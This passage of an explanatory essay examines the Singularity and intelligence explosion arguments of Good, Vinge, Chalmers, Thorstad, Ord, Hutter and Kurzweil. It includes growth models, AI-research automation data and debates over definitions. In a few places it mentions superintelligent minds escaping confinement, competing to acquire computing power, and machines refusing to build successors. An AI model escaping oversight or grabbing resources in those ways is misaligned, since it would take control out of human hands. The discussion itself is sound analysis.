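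The physics is sound, at least for a black hole large enough that gravity at the horizon pulls almost equally on the traveller's head and feet. The horizon has no physical surface, and even careful measurements on the spot would not reveal it, because its exact position depends on what happens later. A flash of light that seems to be escaping today may turn out to have been trapped if enough matter falls in tomorrow.

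In this comparison the horizon marks a point of no return, whereas Vinge's wall marks a limit on what people can see from outside. The two may come at different times. People could lose the ability to reverse a development while they could still predict its results, as when a ship can no longer stop before the rocks. They could also be unable to predict events that they still had the power to halt. Bostrom's traveller illustrates how people might pass a point of no return without noticing. Loss of foresight should be easier to notice, because forecasts that used to succeed would begin to fail.

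### Whether anyone could confirm it

Vinge expected signs of the Singularity. Beforehand, automation would take over increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. When it happened, it might seem as though all our artefacts had suddenly woken up. But these are mostly signs of machine intelligence, not of unpredictability, and he was less sure of them in 1998. His list of scenarios that year grouped a Singularity that does not happen with one that nobody can recognise. He also recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that a gentle version, in which humanity and its machines become one large organism, had happened centuries earlier.

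How strange the present feels is poor evidence either way. In June 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that this was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be" (Fortune, 2025). The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, warns against relying on the opposite impression, that the present is strange, because an exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point on it. He thinks people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight.

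Failed forecasts alone would not confirm it either, since wars, accidents and the fall of Maxwell's balanced rocks are hard to predict even when no superior mind is involved. A better test would give people and AI systems the same questions about important events. If both did badly, chance or poor information would be a likely explanation. If the AI systems did well while unaided people did little better than guessing, and people still did little better after studying the systems' reasons, that would be evidence for the kind of limit Vinge described. However, the test could not detect missing concepts, because nobody can write a question about something they have no idea of. Only people or machines that had acquired the concepts could confirm that others lacked them.

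The claim that nothing at all can be foreseen is easier to refute than to confirm. A few detailed forecasts would refute it if they came true more often than luck could explain.

### Forecasting what lies beyond

Most people who call the future unforeseeable also make predictions about it. Vinge warned of human extinction, and of a world in which minds of roughly human ability survive as components of larger ones. He also urged people to choose starting conditions that would make the outcome less hostile. Bostrom pointed out that such advice makes no sense if the future is completely unpredictable, because nobody could know which actions would help. Vinge's advice depends on the weaker version of his claim, in which people can predict a little way ahead.

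Kurzweil's forecasts go much further. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about his 2005 book for the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he repeats that the Singularity is hard to see past, then describes life after it, including virtual Mediterranean beaches. Several of his forecasts are for dates well before 2045, his horizon, so they don't contradict that claim. But he also predicts that fifty years after the interview, non-biological intelligence will vastly exceed biological intelligence, and he expects people to go on living and learning among these technologies.

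He could defend this by saying that he predicts only broad outcomes, as the novice does in chess. But he would need to know what future minds will want, and he assumes they will want health, pleasure, knowledge and longer lives, much as people do now. He bases this assumption on the merger of human and machine minds, since he counts the machines' intelligence as human. If their goals changed as their intelligence grew, he would be like a novice who predicts that a grandmaster will win, without knowing that the grandmaster no longer wants to.

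## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Vinge expected superintelligence to follow soon after the first machine that could match a human mind, and his reason came from I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

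The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever needed to make. Good added the condition, which later writers often leave out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He still wanted one built soon, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on it. Most of the paper sets out a theory of how brains handle meaning, because he expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

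Good's argument begins with a machine already far more intelligent than people. He assumes that someone can build one and that each successor will improve significantly on the last.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, filled in the missing steps. His argument has three premises:

- Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
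- Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claims much less about timing than Vinge or Kurzweil did. Each premise also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence.

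Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

Some philosophers and scientists reject the first of these arguments. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes, since his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle holds that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A machine that behaved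 like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

The argument from evolution is weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may evolve only through extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so our existence is little evidence that it evolves easily. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) accepted that this raised enough doubt that he should rely mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

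In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Machine learning, one of several routes he listed, has since advanced much further than brain simulation. Many critics of the intelligence explosion now grant the first premise, at least for the sake of argument.

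The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Computer programs and learning algorithms almost always leave room for improvement. To deny the premise, a critic would have to say that human intelligence is already at a maximum, or that people can build systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Neither is very plausible, and programs already play chess and Go far better than any person.

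Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence was growing anyway. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

### Why the conclusion depends on proportionality

For the third premise, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a sequence. The first machine to surpass its makers in intelligence does so by some margin. It uses its extra intelligence to design a successor that surpasses it by at least the same margin, and each successor does likewise. After enough generations, the result is a superintelligence.

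The argument works only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. It has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence requires a hundredfold rise on some suitable measure, and that the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers. Whether machines reach superintelligence then depends on the size of the later gains.

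| Gain over the previous generation | Generations needed for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation) | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (half the previous gain) | Impossible, because the total rise never exceeds about 21% |

The thesis can fail even if intelligence has no ceiling, as in the middle row, where superintelligence would never arrive in practice.

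The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains may converge, as in the last row. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every generation to improve by at least a fixed margin. That requirement makes the argument valid, but it leaves open whether anyone will build such a series of machines.

His evidence that someone will is weak. He argues that a gain of 10 per cent would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a larger gain next time. For example, he says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, and an average person was relatively small, but enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance.

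Chalmers called proportionality perhaps the most promising place to attack his argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in 2012 concentrated on it. The philosopher David Thorstad takes it up in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He objects that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so his success does not show whether large returns would continue through many generations of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And the computers Turing designed could not design anything themselves, so the example does not include even one full cycle of the process. The thesis could still be true, but these objections leave Chalmers's example providing almost no support for it.

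As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a small rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would produce some of the same effects. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described an explosion of speed alone, without any increase in intelligence. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in singular growth, and infinitely many fit into four years. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks whether the machines would notice an explosion if everything around them sped up equally.

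### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The argument so far assumes that one number can measure intelligence. Many researchers doubt this even for people, and a scale devised for people may not suit machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any scale people devised would be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that such a scale would still measure something people care about.

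He also offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on general intelligence. It requires an ability that systems can use to build other systems with more of that same ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. The argument also requires other abilities to increase along with the first. A machine that programs better may well reason better about science. Whether it would also be wiser or happier is much less clear, though it might be better at building wiser or happier machines.

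This version avoids the objection but supports a weaker conclusion. AI systems could become extraordinarily good at improving AI systems while remaining mediocre at diplomacy. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that standard tests miss much of what matters in human thought, including choosing worthwhile goals and knowing when to abandon them. If he is right, the abilities that tests measure could improve explosively without these others improving too. Others add that intelligence is partly social and does not belong to single minds.

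People who agree on what to measure may still disagree on the scale. Thorstad cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. He infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow even faster than exponentially. But Ord points out that Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises by the same amount each year, the odds rise exponentially.

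Ord's point weakens Thorstad's evidence from games, but it is an equal problem for Chalmers, because "10 per cent more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. Chalmers concedes that his argument could succeed on one measure and fail on the logarithm of that measure. He would accept only measures that roughly match people's ordinary judgements of intelligence, but people form those judgements by comparing themselves with one another, which gives them little basis for judging minds a hundred times more capable.

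### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's main objection, which does not depend on the scale, is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by devoting ever more people and money to it. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would meet the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

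The chip figures are a good answer to Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI systems might become easier to improve as they got better. Research effort had risen enormously while computers doubled in capability every 18 months, but Bostrom assumed it had stayed roughly constant.

They are a weaker answer to Good's argument. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold fall in productivity means that each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. That extra effort came from training and hiring more people. If computers had been doing the research, each doubling might also have doubled the number of researchers, and effort would have grown much faster than difficulty. To answer Good, one would have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows.

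Economists have a standard way to compare the two. Ord sets out an equation introduced by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

In recent models of AI research, A is how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

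If L stays fixed, A grows more and more slowly in percentage terms. But once AI systems do the research, labour equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by A, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when each needs half the computation. Putting L = CA into the equation changes the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. With C constant, percentage growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer, even though AI does all the research.

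Thorstad's other objections concern limits. Hardware improvements need mines, factories and power stations, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers and Hutter agree that physics rules out infinite speed or intelligence, but they reply that brains and today's computers are far from the physical limits. An explosion could still stop long before reaching those limits. Ord lists some nearer ceilings, such as the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and training data that omit much of what people know.

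### What the models of a software explosion measure

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and several colleagues have used models of this kind to study a software explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) gave about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They call these figures guesses, and the estimates depend heavily on values such as λ and β, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

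In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and other economists again assume that AI can do research as well as a person, and model how its efficiency grows. Ord points out that their model describes an explosion in the amount of efficient AI labour rather than in intelligence. If efficiency rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they need not be cleverer than before. In Vinge's terms, this would be weak superhumanity.

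Ord thinks the models may still give a lower limit on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if it were worthwhile. But he doubts that even unlimited labour would be enough for every kind of task. Much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Where nobody can score the answers reliably, more computation may not help, and even an infinite A might not give AI systems human-level ability at every task.

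### Whether a shortage of chips would stall the loop

AI research takes computers as well as labour, because researchers train experimental models to see which ideas work. A thousand times as many AI researchers would not get a thousand times as much done if they all had to queue for the same computers.

Thorstad borrows an argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a step that takes up a tenth of a process's time cannot go any faster, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. For example, if a research project takes nine weeks of thinking and programming followed by a one-week experiment, AI researchers who thought infinitely fast would still need a week for the experiment.

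Those who expect a software explosion reply that researchers with abundant labour could choose their experiments more carefully, try ideas on smaller models and stop failing runs early. Better software would also let each experiment use less computation, so the same chips could run more experiments. Sceptics answer that some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones. If the important experiments have to be as large as the leading models, and those models keep growing, a fixed stock of chips will run fewer and fewer of them.

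In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how readily research labour could replace computing power. Their estimates suggested that it could in their basic model, but not in a second model that accounted for the growing size of the leading AI systems. The data therefore support either side, depending on whether AI progress requires large experiments.

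Even with a bottleneck, the effect could still be large. Ord notes that a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the pace never rose again. That falls well short of Good's explosion, but it could leave people with very little time to respond.

### Deciding not to build the next machine

Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might ban AI research or lose interest in it. AI systems might also refuse to create their successors, because people designed them to or because they realised that more intelligent successors would not serve their interests.

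He does not think such restraint is certain to last. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, most agreed that their government would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. One machine with a strong drive to build a more intelligent successor might be enough to restart the process. Other machines of its kind might keep it in check, but if it were the first, nothing might be able to stop it.

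### Whether the loop is running

AI systems already help build AI systems, and Klainerman gives two examples. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own programming software and tests the results, and some of the changes make it better at making further changes. Both are examples of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI.

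Klainerman argues that such cases fall far short of Good's explosion, because people still set the objectives and design the framework. He compares them to attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison illustrates that improving the parts may not produce a self-sustaining whole, but it does not show that AI researchers will meet the same obstacle. He also doubts that a machine optimising for a fixed goal could have discovered calculus or general relativity. This is a serious doubt about how far an explosion could go, but it is less relevant to whether one could begin, since much AI research consists of small improvements to existing methods.

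*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, sets a stricter test than whether a loop exists. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, as the example with λ below β shows.

Measurements of AI ability are not enough on their own to apply this test. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March reduced the values for recent systems by up to 20 per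 cent. By May the best systems had reached the limit of what METR could measure, because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

The trend shows that AI systems have improved faster, but it doesn't explain why. AI companies were also buying far more chips, and this outside input would raise the time horizon even if AI contributed nothing to the research. Ord adds that the time horizon is much like a machine's average time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task METR sets, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

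Anthropic has published more direct figures about its own work. In September 2026 it reported that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

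The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to remove half the total time. As AI's share of the work rises, speed can therefore increase little at first and much more later, provided that the remaining tasks can also be automated.

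Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That could change as AI systems take over more of the research, and Ord warns that the change may be hard to predict. In his models, tiny differences near the threshold determine whether growth dies out or explodes, and the available measures of intelligence are rough and noisy. A few years of data can't settle the question either, because returns may later strengthen or weaken.

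## Whether the Singularity and an intelligence explosion are the same event

If AI research became self-sustaining and set off an intelligence explosion, many writers would call the result the Singularity. In 2010, Chalmers distinguished three uses of the word. Loosely, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable results. Very strictly, it refers to a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Its "core" sense is Good's explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers adopts this sense, which makes the Singularity and the explosion identical by definition. His 2012 reply to commentators likewise defines "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)" as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

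Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, a paper on AI and law, notes that some people would define the Singularity as human-level AI, some as superintelligence, and some as an intelligence explosion. Others require two of these or all three, which makes seven possible definitions.

Anyone who connects the two events may be making one of three claims:

- The Singularity and an intelligence explosion are the same event.
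- An intelligence explosion would cause the Singularity.
- Neither can happen without the other.

Anyone who claims that one of the two causes the other has to treat the Singularity and an intelligence explosion as separate events, because nothing causes itself. Vinge made this causal claim in 1993, when he wrote that progress would be much more rapid once superhuman intelligence was driving it. Two events can also be distinct even if they always occur together, as thunder and lightning are.

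### Four test cases

An intelligence explosion might level off soon after it starts. For example, AI systems could take over the improvement of AI software and make it 30 times as efficient in a year, but then make no further progress until someone builds new chip factories. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three kinds: those that need only better software, those that also need better chip technology, and those that need improvements in chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays because developers only have to train new models, while factories take much longer to build. Hutter doubts that better algorithms could sustain an explosion at all if computing power stayed fixed.

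If progress stalled slightly above the level of the best human researchers, people could still follow events, and ordinary life might change little. Eliot mentions the view that an explosion could be "more of a whimper than a bang". Chalmers would not call stalled progress of this kind an explosion, because it stops short of superintelligence. But on his definition, nobody could be sure an explosion was under way until it had nearly finished.

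Superintelligence might also arrive slowly. Human engineers could reach it through a century of small yearly improvements to AI, without any machine designing its successor. Chalmers describes a case in between, a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which machines would still design their successors but people would control the pace. The builders would give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, study them, and only then decide whether to allow the next generation.

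AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of AI, reports expert opinions that rapid progress and self-improvement need not coincide. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce very large leaps before self-improvement becomes important. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects the rise to superintelligence to begin gradually. Vinge's Singularity depends on superhuman minds, not on how quickly they arrive, so a slow rise could still bring it about.

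Human and machine minds might merge without an intelligence explosion. People could have memory implants that work so closely with the brain that nobody can tell whether the brain or the implant did the remembering. The merger would be complete even if the implants never improved.

An intelligence explosion could even prevent a lasting merger of human and machine minds. Hutter argues that a biological brain has limited capacity, so only the artificial part of an enhanced brain could undergo one. That part would gradually do more of the thinking until the biological part became unnecessary. Kurzweil could still count the result as human, but the merger would have lasted only until machine thinking replaced human thinking.

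In the last case, an explosion leaves human minds and physical surroundings unchanged. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. An inward explosion inside a sealed data centre could in principle produce superintelligence without affecting anyone outside, but that isolation is unlikely to last. Vinge expected superintelligent minds to escape confinement, and Hutter expects competition among them to favour those that acquire more computing power.

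The table compares the four cases with the five senses.

| Case | Growth | Limit on prediction | Intelligence explosion | Merger of minds | Physical and virtual reality indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion that stalls just above human level | Only briefly, in AI | No | Yes, unless the definition requires superintelligence | No | No |
| Superintelligence reached slowly by human engineers | Possibly, afterwards | Yes, if the new minds direct events | No | No | No |
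| Memory implants that never improve | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Explosion sealed inside a data centre | No | Not for events outside | Yes | No | No |

The two events are therefore the same only if "the Singularity" means Good's explosion. In the other senses, either can happen without the other, though an explosion could still cause a Singularity under the right conditions. An explosion would speed up the whole economy only if cheap machine intelligence could replace the other things that production needs. It would limit prediction only if the new minds directed events. It would lead to a merger of human and machine minds, or to virtual reality indistinguishable from physical reality, only if someone built the necessary devices and people used them.

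Joining human and machine minds could set off an intelligence explosion, rather than result from one. Yudkowsky suggests that people with brain-computer interfaces would use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces.

### Solomonoff's speed-up

In Chalmers's very strict sense, an intelligence explosion would be a singularity only if it made some quantity infinite by a definite date. The simplest argument that this could happen is in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He expected machines to begin working on their own improvement several years before they approached general human ability.

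In his speed-up, the machines doing the research run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Chalmers adds rising intelligence by supposing that each machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Both speed and intelligence would then pass every finite level within four years.

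The machines in the example never become infinitely fast if no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 3 months. These also add up to four years, but the machines are only 32 times as fast by then.

| Years from the start | Speed if every doubling takes 2 years | Speed with a floor of 3 months | Speed with no floor |
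|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 32 times | Infinite |
| 6 | 8 times | 8,192 times | – |
| 10 | 32 times | 537 million times | – |

With the floor, growth speeds up for less than four years and then settles into an ordinary exponential with a very short doubling time.

### Ord's theorem

Ord generalises this result, starting from the fact that every feedback loop takes time to complete one pass. He calls this the generation time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. In AI development, the steps can last months or years, because a new system can help improve its successor only once it exists.

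Growth equations such as dA/dt = kA<sup>2</sup> leave out these steps by treating improvement as continuous. With k at 0.1 a year and A starting at 1, the continuous equation makes A infinite at year 10. If the gains arrive only once a year, so that A rises by 0.1A<sup>2</sup> at the end of each year, A reaches 6.1 at year 10. By year 15 it is about 16,000 and growing ever faster, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

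Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if it meets two conditions, and only then:

- The generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains add up without bound, so that A eventually passes every finite level.

A process that fails one condition does not produce a singularity, however easily it meets the other. If the first pass takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the passes become arbitrarily short. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so infinitely many passes would take forever. There is no singularity even if each pass multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. If A started at 2, it would be 8 after one pass, 2,048 after two and a 620-digit number after three.

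If pass number n instead takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A, infinitely many passes take about 101 years. The gains still add up without bound, so this growth is singular. How quickly the passes get shorter matters most, because the gain from each pass can shrink as long as it does not shrink too fast.

A falling doubling time is therefore not enough to show that growth is singular. Even if every pass takes a full year, the doubling time can fall towards zero because each pass brings a larger gain. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. This growth is faster than exponential, but the measure would never become infinite if the pattern continued. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

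### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Rewriting the software tools around an AI model may take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the whole system, so they would probably run out of gains if the other parts stayed the same. If there is a floor and each pass multiplies A by the same factor, he expects an explosion to go through these phases:

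- Phase 0: people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI does more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: AI does all the research and the generation time stops falling. A grows exponentially again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- Phase 3: A approaches an upper limit and levels off.

Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a singularity is more likely. In the usual growth equation, where A is raised to a power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. When he accounts for the fact that growth happens in steps, it reaches a singularity only if the generation time also shrinks quickly enough.

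The theorem is certain, but the floor, or minimum time per pass, depends on engineering and could greatly affect how fast A grows. If A doubles on each pass, it grows 16-fold in a year with a floor of three months, and about a billionfold in 30 days with a floor of one day. Neither case is a mathematical singularity, but people might manage to respond to the slower one.

### Whether anyone would notice

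Hutter raises a different problem with treating an explosion as a single, recognisable event. He imagines a society of software people in a virtual world that runs on ever faster computers. If everything in that world speeds up equally, its inhabitants notice nothing, because an hour's conversation still seems to take an hour. If they can see out, the outside world appears to slow down. If computing power became infinite by some date, the outside world would appear to stop, and they could live through an endless future before that date arrived outside.

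Hutter points out that this is the reverse of what happens with a black hole. An astronaut who falls into one reaches the centre in a finite time by her own clock, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never cross the horizon.

People outside the virtual world would see its inhabitants speed up. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind, until their equipment could no longer keep up. Hutter adds that maximally compressed information looks like random noise, so a society that stored its data efficiently might look like noise from outside. Neither group would then perceive an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks in what sense one would have happened.

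If a virtual society has only become faster, the simplest answer is that no intelligence explosion has happened. Its inhabitants think the same thoughts sooner, and Chalmers also does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. But people outside who depended on what the society did could no longer follow the events that affected them, so they would have reached a limit on prediction without an intelligence explosion.

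The puzzle is less difficult if intelligence itself rises. Inhabitants could keep a list of problems they had failed to solve and try them again later. Solving many of them in much less subjective time than before would be evidence that they had become more intelligent, even if their whole world had also sped up. But the test works only if extra computing power goes into better thinking. Hutter notes that the society might use it to add inhabitants instead. No individual would then become more intelligent, though the society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant.

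### Whether to drop the concept

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an argument for abandoning the concept of the Singularity altogether. It takes the form of a trilemma, a choice between three options that are all meant to be unacceptable to believers:

- The concept is literal. It then refers to a mathematical singularity, which probably never occurs in nature. A simple formula for water circling a drain, for example, makes the speed infinite at the centre, but no real water moves infinitely fast.
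- The concept is metaphorical. It then refers to a radical transformation brought about by accelerating technology. The evidence does not show that this is coming, because the data that fit an exponential curve fit an S-curve equally well.
- The concept is neither. Predictions that use it are then meaningless, and nobody could ever show them to be false.

The argument does not rule out superhuman machines. It recommends that researchers give up looking for the right definition and work on real problems.

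The literal option is mostly right about speed and computing power, but a literal singularity can also be harmless. If a machine's error rate falls from one in 100 tasks to one in 1,000 and then to zero, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy has risen only from 99 to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that another choice of coordinates removes it. A measure of AI ability could therefore become infinite without any transformation of society.

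Believers don't need growth to remain exponential indefinitely, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling could transform society just as thoroughly. The objection to the metaphorical option therefore rests on a false assumption. The 2023 argument also appeals to a "slowdown hypothesis", according to which general intelligence requires many processes that nobody has begun to study. Each newly discovered process would need its own research, as would its interactions with the others, so progress would slow. This is a reason to expect a later date, but it doesn't show that the total rise would be small.

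The objection about trends also does not apply to Chalmers's core sense, which requires only that machines designing better machines lead rapidly to superintelligence. This claim is meaningful, and his case for it does not depend on fitting a curve to past progress. He is presented in the trilemma as inconsistent because he describes an infinite explosion and then admits that physics forbids it, but his core sense involves no infinity. The claim may still be false, for example if the gains shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.

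Chalmers replies that a process which took speed and intelligence far beyond human levels in a short time would be "similar enough" to a mathematical singularity to justify the name. In the example with a floor of three months, machines would be 8,192 times as fast after six years, compared with only eight times as fast without the feedback. The people affected would have little reason to care that the speedup was finite. Ord similarly argues that an explosion that never approached infinity could still be dangerous, because safety research and public decisions could fall far behind.

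This is a good reason to keep studying such a rise, but people can do so without the word "singularity". According to AISafety.info, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, now seldom use it. They use more specific terms, such as "intelligence explosion" for the feedback loop and "hard takeoff" for a sudden rise to superintelligence. These terms are better for discussing how machine intelligence might grow, but they don't cover the merging of human and machine minds or the loss of the distinction between physical and virtual reality. "The Singularity" is still useful for asking whether all these changes would happen together, as long as writers say which changes they mean.

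## Joining individual human minds to machines

Kurzweil expects people to join their minds to machines as the machines improve, so he expects the changes called the Singularity to arrive together. Vinge had already listed close links between people and computers as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil put such links into a sequence and dated most of the steps.

### Kurzweil's timetable

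Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue he wrote to explain his book, describes these steps:

- By the end of the 2020s, machines match human intelligence. Kurzweil estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second could do the work of every region of a brain, and he expected scientists to learn the right algorithms by studying brains.
- Nanobots enter people's brains, add machine intelligence to each person's own and connect brains over the internet.
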